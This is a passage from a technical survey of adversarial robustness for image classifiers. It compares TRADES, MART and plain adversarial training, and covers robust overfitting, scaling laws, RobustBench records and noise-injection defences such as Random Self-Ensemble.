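| TRADES, β = 6 | 2.259 | 0.661 |
| MART, λ = 6 | 2.017 | 1.209 |

The mixture and TRADES with β = 1 give a lower loss to the network that the attack fools, because its confidence on the clean image outweighs its failure under attack. The other three give a lower loss to the robust network.

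### Which loss to prefer

The same trade-off appears in real training. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β, at a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255), and tested it with 20-step PGD. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy, to 50.6%, and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point over the whole range of β.

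Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the mixture with plain adversarial training, using PGD for both. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture scored 84.7% on clean images and 37.6% under attack, against 79.6% and 41.9% for plain adversarial training, so it gained about as much clean accuracy as it lost in robust accuracy. The tradeoff was more favorable on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the mixture raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 99.2% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points.

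The evidence for TRADES and MART depends heavily on the test. In the original experiments, a wide network trained with TRADES at β = 6 reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, later trained all three losses with one recipe, kept the best checkpoint of each run, and averaged three runs. Their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show much smaller differences:

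| Loss | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 79.7% | 52.1% | 47.6% |
| MART, λ = 6 | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.7% |

On this network, MART leads under PGD but not under AutoAttack, and it loses five points of clean accuracy. TRADES loses 3.3 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.9 points of robustness. The ranking changes with the data. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet-28-10, TRADES matched plain adversarial training under AutoAttack and had 3.4 points more clean accuracy, while MART was about one point more robust than either.

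Plain adversarial training is therefore a sensible default. The mixture suits easy data, small budgets, or uses where accuracy on clean images matters most. TRADES is better for adjusting the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, or for making use of unlabelled images. However, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that its training can be unstable and its robustness overstated. Constrained training can learn the weight β, which otherwise has to be set by trial and error. MART needs testing on the data at hand, with AutoAttack as well as PGD.

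None of these losses has a firm guarantee for deep networks. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) proves that, with most common families of classifiers, no useful bound connects a low loss to a low robust error when the loss is convex and evaluated at the worst perturbation. Zhong proposes smooth alternatives and reports that they beat TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy.

### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

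If robust training lowers ordinary accuracy whatever the loss function, the cause may lie in the task. Tsipras and colleagues built a simple classification problem where this is provably the case. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of the other d features is almost pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean η × y, where η is tiny.

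With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is nearly useless on its own, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 × y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of this average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

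No classifier can have both advantages. To be right more than 95% of the time on clean data, it must sometimes follow the weak features when they contradict the first one. In clean data, such a contradiction nearly always means that the first feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. But an attacker can produce the same contradiction in the 95% of cases where the first feature is right, and the classifier cannot distinguish the two. Each clean example it gets right this way therefore leads to 19 errors under attack, since 95/5 = 19. In general, if the first feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19% at 99% clean accuracy, and at most 76% at 96%.

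More data does not help here, because the limit holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also found signs of the same mechanism in real images. A linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7 put weight on pixels only weakly related to the label, and adversarial training removed that weight. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most informative pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

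### Too little data, or the wrong definition

One reply is that image datasets do not look like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, some smooth function classifies every image correctly under any change within a budget of r. The function picks whichever class is nearer, and a change smaller than r cannot bring an image closer to another class than to its own. According to Wang and colleagues, that paper also measured common datasets and found the classes usually more than twice the budget apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists, but the theorem does not show how to use a limited training set to find one that also works on new images.

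The conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy may come from too little training data. Wang and colleagues restate a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues for two classes drawn from normal distributions in d dimensions. One labelled example is enough for 1% ordinary error, but robust learning needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d / log d. With fewer, any learning method is close to guessing under attack. In this setting the conflict disappears with unlimited data, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge. Unlabelled examples can supply much of the extra data, which is the idea behind robust self-training. In the version in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), an ordinary classifier labels extra images, and the robust network then trains on these and the original images with the TRADES loss. *Intriguing Properties of Robust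 Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

An experiment by Tsipras and colleagues seems to conflict with this reply. They varied the size of the training set and found that with few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, much as data augmentation does. With more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. If a shortage of data were the whole cause, the loss in accuracy should shrink as data grows. The experiment does not refute the reply, because the datasets may still be too small to show this.

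The other reply is that the definition is at fault. Robust accuracy requires the same label everywhere within the budget, even where the true label changes. In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates in strips of width ε. The perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can always move a point into the next strip. But the moved point belongs to the other class, and the classifier labels it correctly. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and 50% robust error, so it counts as more robust. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has a similar feature. With the numbers above, a typical attacked input is millions of times more likely to have come from the other class. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile it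 with accuracy.

This objection is strong for large perturbation budgets and ambiguous images. It is weaker at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where people nearly always see the same object after the attack. There, the separation result and the need for data better explain the drop in ordinary accuracy, but they don't establish how much of it is avoidable.

### The cost in 186 published models

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack.

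The measured loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which ordinary models the robust ones are compared with. Bunzel used the best accuracy, the median and the median of the top ten among ordinary models on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and also the best ordinary model up to each robust model's year. Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. Of the 184 models matched this way, 94 had no accuracy figure for the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. The "exact match" column excludes those 94.

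| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact match only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
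| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The matched gap better estimates how much adversarial training itself lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it agrees with the 7.9-point drop that Mądry and colleagues reported for one network in 2017. The gap to the best ordinary model also includes differences in architecture and training data, but it is the relevant figure for someone choosing between a robust model and the most accurate one available. Comparing models from the same year changes little, because the record for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.4% in 2019.

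The gap in clean accuracy between robust models and the best ordinary model varies widely. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest gap was 4.3 points, for a hybrid of a robust and an ordinary classifier, and the largest was 54.8 points. The ten most robust models averaged 93.7% clean accuracy, a gap of 5.9 points, so high robustness does not have to bring the largest loss of clean accuracy. Larger networks and more data help with both robustness and clean accuracy, and over a quarter of the 98 models used extra data.

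The stand-ins can be poor matches. Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which probably understates the loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 the loss seems to be overstated. Bunzel puts the top model, at 75.1% clean accuracy, 20.2 points below its stand-in. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.3%, which is the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, whereas a WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.8% on CIFAR-100. The exact-match gap of 14.0 points is therefore more reliable than the 17.5-point gap, though it is based on ten models. The filter for models without extra data is also doubtful, since the best "no extra data" entry on ImageNet has the same 91.0% accuracy as CoCa, an image-text foundation model. Some figure captions contradict the tables, including one that puts every robust CIFAR-10 model below 64% clean accuracy.

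### Attempts to shrink the gap in 2026

Wang and colleagues looked for parts of adversarial training that lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. They focused on "boundary" images, which the network labels correctly but misclassifies under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the full perturbation budget. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reducing the training perturbation of these images to a tenth, or to zero, hardly changed the final robustness, and reducing it to a tenth improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of the other images greatly reduced robustness.

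Their method, RAAT (Robust Alignment Adversarial Training), therefore attacks boundary images with only a tenth of the budget. It also adds a consistency term. The training program makes two augmented copies of an image (for example, with different crops), attacks both and blends the results. The network's prediction on this blend should match the same blend of its predictions on the two clean copies. The network's answer can then vary smoothly within the budget as long as the label stays the same.

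With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RAAT scored 83.7% on clean images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 51.8%, but clean accuracy stayed at 87.5%. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5% and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 25.7%. An earlier consistency method came within 0.3 points of RAAT on each of the ResNet-18 figures, and results vary by about that much between runs.

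A stronger version adds weight averaging and other existing techniques. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, it reached 82.8% clean and 51.7% robust accuracy, against 83.5% and 49.9% for weight averaging alone. The 1.8-point gain in robust accuracy is larger than the 0.7-point loss in clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-18 in VanillaBench scores 93.0% on CIFAR-10, so RAAT still leaves a gap of 9.3 points, down from 10.1.

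*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) changes the network's last layer instead of the loss. An ordinary last layer scores each class by multiplying the image's features by a set of weights. Wang instead uses the distance from the features to a typical example of each class, which reacts less to small changes but also separates similar classes less well. To recover accuracy, the method builds these typical examples partly from the original layer's predictions on the current batch. Wang reports that retraining only the last layer makes existing adversarially trained models more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Choosing a predicted class is a discrete step that can cause gradient masking, so Wang also tests the method with attacks built on substitute models, including the original network.

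## Training data, network size and when to stop

The choice between plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART makes little difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But stopping at the right epoch can add eight points, and a much larger training set can add more.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point in adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images rises. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training of image classifiers, test error usually holds steady or keeps falling, even after the network fits its training images perfectly.

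Their rerun of the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues gives the typical curve. Training looks normal for 100 epochs. The program then cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, and soon afterwards robust test accuracy jumps to its peak of 56.8% under ten-step PGD. It then declines to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the training loss improves steadily throughout. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and their peaks were lower.

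The same thing happened on every dataset that Rice and colleagues tried, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Images and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result comes from continuing the training of a published network, and its final accuracy varied by almost nine points between epochs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Under L2 budgets, the drop was smaller on CIFAR-10 (2.7 points) but again very large on ImageNet.

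Rice and colleagues varied the width of a WideResNet and found that networks of every width lost robustness late in training, so using a smaller network does not solve the problem. The best checkpoint kept improving as the network grew. A larger network is therefore worth using if enough compute is available, but its training still needs to stop early.

### Early stopping, and which images to use for it

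The simplest remedy is to save the network during training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy. Early stopping explains much of the lead that TRADES, with its new loss, first had over the network of Mądry and colleagues. The original TRADES score of 56.6% under 20-step PGD came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, and when they stopped plain PGD training early, it reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack.

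Many of these checkpoints, including the one that scored 57.7%, were chosen on the test set. This is bad practice because the reported score is then the highest of a hundred or more on the same images, and it no longer estimates how the network will do on new ones. Rice and colleagues show that choosing on the test set is also unnecessary. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. A ResNet-18 chosen this way scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

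The held-out check that detects catastrophic overfitting can also select which weights to keep, if the program saves them at each new high in accuracy. The trainer then runs the test set only once, at the end. With 1,000 held-out images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect an eight-point decline but too large to choose between two loss functions whose accuracies differ by one point. Published results are easier to interpret when they give both the best and the final accuracy and state which images were used to choose the best.

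Rice and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting: penalties on large weights, cutout (which masks a random square of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). None of them matched early stopping at the end of training, though cutout came closest, at 51.2%. The best of them added 0.4 points when combined with early stopping.

### Averaging, perturbing and interpolating the weights

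Early stopping discards everything the network learns after its robust accuracy peaks. Several later methods instead act on the weights so that robust accuracy falls less late in training.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which takes no part in training. After each update, the program moves the copy slightly towards the current weights:

average = 0.995 × old average + 0.005 × current weights.

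With these numbers, the copy reflects roughly the last 200 updates, and single updates that fit peculiarities of a few training images mostly cancel out. The trainer then uses the copy as the finished classifier. Keeping the copy takes some memory and almost no time. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, this method gave PGD training its six-point gain under AutoAttack but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. It requires the fewest resources of these remedies and should be the default.

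Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images. The aim becomes

minimize over θ the [ max over small v of the average of ( max over allowed δ of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ) ].

In each training step, the program attacks the images as usual, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those attacked images. Each layer's shift is limited in proportion to the size of its weights. The program computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original ones. This favours flat regions, where nearby weights also have a low loss, which should carry over better to new images.

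On RobustBench, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with weight perturbation scores 56.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for the TRADES network of the same architecture. When both networks also train on extra real images, the gain over an earlier method is only half a point (60.0% against 59.5%, on a WideResNet-28-10). A smaller gain would be expected if weight perturbation mainly reduces overfitting, since extra data also reduces it, but two pairs of entries with different training recipes are weak evidence.

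Parameter interpolation, from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), is close to weight averaging but feeds the average back into training. At the end of each epoch, the program replaces the weights with

λ × weights before the epoch + (1 − λ) × weights after it,

and starts the next epoch from the result. The value of λ rises during training. Early on, the network moves almost freely. Late in training, with λ at 0.9, it would keep only a tenth of each epoch's movement. Liu and colleagues designed this against two problems: robust overfitting, and large swings in robust accuracy in the early epochs. They traced the swings in a toy problem with two classes arranged in concentric circles, where the decision boundary moved sharply during exactly those epochs in which robustness dropped.

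Their theorem about overfitting is less convincing. It shows that when λ is near 1, the interpolated network's predictions stay close to those of the network before the epoch. The same holds for any method that slows changes to the weights, and the theorem does not show that the earlier network was better. Support for the method therefore has to come from experiments, and Liu and colleagues report higher robustness for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

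### Why robustness needs more images

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label throughout a box around each training image, rather than only at the image itself. For CIFAR-10, this box has 3,072 dimensions. A large network can learn the right labels around all 50,000 training images without learning a rule that also works around new ones, which shows up as robust overfitting. This is consistent with the theoretical result of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning.

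In experiments by Rice and colleagues, extra data was also the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping. They added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. With the added photographs, robust accuracy still varied by several points from epoch to epoch, even late in training, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

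Real photographs that match a dataset are hard to find in such numbers, so researchers now generate them. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in small steps. Starting from pure noise, it can produce a new image, and if it has learned the classes separately, it can produce one for a requested class, so that the label comes free. RobustBench lists four versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, that show how far this has gone on CIFAR-10:

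| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better diffusion model (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by 13.6 points and clean accuracy by 8.0 between these entries, so at least here the two did not trade off. The gains cannot all be credited to the images, because other parts of the training procedure also changed. Fifty million images from the better generator also helped more than a hundred million from an older one.

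Generated images probably help by filling in plausible examples between the real ones, where the classifier would otherwise have no labels. They help even when the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10 and so had no photographs that the classifier lacks. RobustBench does not count such images as extra data, so a leaderboard entry marked "no extra data" may have used hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

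### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness depends on network size, number of images and image quality. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from seven versions of the image generators. They used nearly every image only once and trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255, the TRADES loss with β = 5, and weight averaging.

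They measured image quality with the FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images as another network represents them. Lower is better, and zero means that the statistics match. Their generators ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The main formula for the test loss is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the floor that remains when both are infinite. Image quality enters through two of the terms:

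B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε.

Worse images therefore raise the lowest loss that training can reach, and they also change how much adding more images helps. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 training runs on the best images, and fitted ε and ζ to runs on three other datasets. The formula predicted the loss on two datasets that were not used in the fit. It failed on the very worst images, so they built a more complicated version for those.

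The paper's fits can be used to decide how to divide computation between network size and number of training images. According to one of them, ten times the computation should go towards a network about 3.6 times larger and 2.7 times as many images if the images are good. With the worst images, the figures are 5.4 and 1.9, since more bad images help little. By all the fits, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it saw. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, scored 71.6% under AutoAttack, against the old record of 70.7%. Halving the best network size requires only about 10% more training computation, which is worthwhile for anyone who will run the classifier many times.

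Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack (rounded to 74% in the paper's abstract) and 93.7% on clean images. A network trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

The same formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also get only about 90% of such attacked images right, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation. The record network used a little over 10^21 operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

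The direction of this forecast is more trustworthy than its numbers. By the paper's cost formula, the largest run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across more than nine powers of ten, based on one family of networks, one dataset and one training method. A better method would follow a different curve. Better images could also reduce the loss. At 10^25 operations, the two fits that include image quality give losses of 0.61 and 0.63 with a good existing generator, and 0.53 and 0.56 with perfect images. Unlimited computation with the existing images would reduce the loss by about as much.

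### The current CIFAR-10 record

That 2024 network still ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Wang also lists it as first in June 2026. An attacker who knows the network can thus make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

Bunzel instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy in the VanillaBench snapshot of July 2026. MeanSparse modifies an already trained network, in this case the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a feature's average with that average, which removes small variations, including many that an attacker introduces.

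Flattening small variations also flattens the gradient, a problem called gradient masking, so AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the operation can keep it in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth function in the backward pass, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Under that attack, MeanSparse's robust accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was supposed to improve. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any accepted test has found, so it puts MeanSparse second.

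RobustBench also lists the same operation on an earlier CIFAR-10 network, where it scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but only 68.94% under the adapted attack. The unmodified network scored 71.07%. In the CIFAR-100 table, the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. The 75.28% figure should not count as the record.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, evaluates ten RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 and calls the one with 70.69% robust accuracy state of the art. The ten models were chosen to cover a wide range, down to a fast-training network at 43.21% that ranks 82nd. The actual top ten on RobustBench range from 73.71% to 67.31%.

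The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024. Progress may have stalled, as the scaling laws suggest, or researchers may have moved on to other problems.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric account of the remaining gap in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They ask how much of the space of possible images a network would confidently classify as, say, a cat. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that it assigns to that class with over 90% confidence.

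To sample this set, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class, stopping once it passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. One measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their main directions, it equals

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

Two equal variances give 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one line.

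The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks from RobustBench, more robust ones had lower ratios, although nobody had trained them for that. The most robust still had a ratio of about 250. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 150 for these networks and about 24 for photographs. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the networks confidently accept vastly more images as cats than people would, a mismatch that Salvatore and colleagues call exponential.

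Most of the sampled images looked like noise to a person. Recognizable animals appeared only for the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest ratios. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these were a horse, a dog and a deer, with ratios between 80 and 140.

The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set which extends in almost every dimension passes close to every point, so any photograph has an image nearby that the network confidently classifies as "cat". Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with random ellipsoids, whose average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as their dimension rises towards 3,072. This shows the trend but not the size of the effect, since 50 is still far above the squared length of the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255, which is about 3. In the real networks, the distance from noise to the set fell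 towards zero as the ratio rose.

This evidence is partly circular. Every sample starts as random noise, which already fills all 3,072 dimensions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain nearly pure noise and the ratio is high. The ratio therefore partly measures how easily the network is fooled, so some correlation with robust accuracy is built in. The 90% threshold also excludes most real photographs from robust networks' sets but not from an ordinary network's set, because robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident about test photographs they label correctly.

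The study gives evidence that the most robust networks still accept many nonsense images. Its evidence that high-dimensional class regions cause these networks' remaining errors is weaker. Testing that causal claim would require training a network to have low-dimensional class regions and checking whether its robust accuracy rises.

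## Adding noise to activations, weights and inputs

PGD training perturbs only the image. Training can also perturb the network by adding values to its activations or weights. Methods that do this differ in how they choose those values and when they stop adding them.

The added noise can be random, for example drawn from a normal distribution, or adversarial, meaning computed from the gradient to raise the loss. Random noise rarely points in the directions that raise the loss most, as Goodfellow and colleagues found when they trained on noisy images.

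Noise can be added only during training or also at prediction time. If it is added only during training, the result is an ordinary deterministic network that can be tested with any standard attack. If it is also added at prediction time, the network's outputs are random, and so are the gradients that an attacker computes. Each PGD step then follows the gradient for one noise draw, which may differ greatly from the gradient for the next. A network can look more robust just because its gradients are noisy, which is a form of gradient masking.

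N-FGSM adds noise to the input image only during training, while randomized smoothing adds it at prediction time and derives a statistical guarantee from many noisy copies of the image.

### Input noise on a finished network

The method that needs the least computation adds noise to the images that an already trained network receives. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) tested it against PGD and the C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner, which searches for the smallest L2 change that causes a wrong label. Both attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to the attacked images raised it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Image compression and coarser colours worked about as well, so the size of the disturbance mattered more than its type.

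These recoveries depend on an attacker who ignores the defence. An attack tuned for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary, so random noise often moves the image back across it. An attacker who expects noise can go further past the boundary. When Dziedzic and Krishnan gave the attacker knowledge of the noise and unlimited steps, accuracy fell to 0%.

### What noise adds to the training loss

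Training with noise has a better mathematical justification. Let ℓ(ε) be the loss on one image when the program adds noise ε to the input or to some layer. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(ε) ≈ ℓ(0) + ε·g + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose the entries of ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The gradient term then averages to zero, because every push has an equally likely opposite. In the last term, only the diagonal of H survives the averaging, which leaves

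average loss ≈ ℓ(0) + (σ²/2) × trace(H).

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, so it measures the total curvature of the loss. Training with small Gaussian noise therefore approximates ordinary training with a penalty on curvature.

The two-input classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD has weights (2, −1) and a margin of 0.8, so it gives the correct class a probability p of 0.69. The trace is p(1 − p) × (2² + 1²) ≈ 1.07. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.005 × 1.07, or about 0.005. The worst perturbation with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.103, about 19 times as much, because an attacker can exploit the gradient term, which averages to zero under random noise.

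*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) interprets the extra term as a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the largest ratio between a change in the loss and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant limits how much any attacker can raise the loss. This interpretation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex, so a curvature of +10 in one direction can cancel a curvature of −10 in another in the trace.

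Convexity does not guarantee that a small trace gives a small Lipschitz constant either. The trace measures curvature, while the Lipschitz constant measures slope, and even a steep straight line has no curvature. The two are linked in special cases. In the two-input example, the trace is proportional to the squared length of the weights, so reducing it tends to make the classifier less sensitive. The same holds for a ReLU network in any region where its scores are linear. But the factor p(1 − p) also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so training can lower the penalty without making the scores any less sensitive.

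The effect of noise also depends on its type. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) confirm that Gaussian noise acts as a curvature penalty. They find that impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, instead approximates a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, and so acts on slope directly. They alternate clean and noisy training data and scale the noisy updates to match the size of the clean gradients. They aim to improve accuracy on clean, noisy and unfamiliar images, not to resist attacks.

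### Random Self-Ensemble

Liu, Cheng and colleagues use random noise in both training and prediction. Their method, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), puts a noise layer before every convolution:

1. For each training update, draw fresh Gaussian noise for every noise layer, compute the loss with that noise in place, and update the weights as usual.
2. To classify a new image, run it through the network several times with fresh noise each time.
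3. Add up the probabilities from all the runs and choose the class with the highest total.

For the VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first convolution and 0.1 before the others. A standard deviation of 0.2 equals 51 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so the small-noise expansion is only a rough guide to the noise's effect. The researchers averaged 50 runs in the main experiments but found that about ten are enough.

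Training minimizes the average of −ln p over the noise, where p is the probability of the correct class, whereas prediction uses the average of p. The average of −ln p is never smaller than −ln of the average p, so training lowers an upper bound on the loss of the averaged classifier. If p is 0.9 for one noise draw and 0.3 for another, the average loss is about 0.655, while the loss of the averaged prediction is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511.

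The network needs to be trained with the noise. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues added noise only at prediction time, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to about 20%. Adding noise only during training produced a usable classifier, but it was less robust than RSE under weaker attacks.

Their main test was a version of the C&W attack that takes the random layers into account. A constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error rather than keeping the change small, so a higher c means a stronger attack. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, at five values of c, were:

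| Defence | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 8.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Training on FGSM images | 27.0% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Noisy training images and capped activations | 75.1% | 47.9% | 30.9% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| RSE | 90.0% | 86.1% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 34.8% |

The comparison leaves out PGD training, the strongest alternative. Liu, Cheng and colleagues plot it separately and describe it as slightly better than RSE, though about ten times slower to train. The same value of c leads to different amounts of change on different networks, so c is not a perturbation budget. The changes were small, with an average L2 distortion of 0.21, compared with RobustBench's L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. At that distortion, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against the ordinary network and about 20% of the time against RSE.

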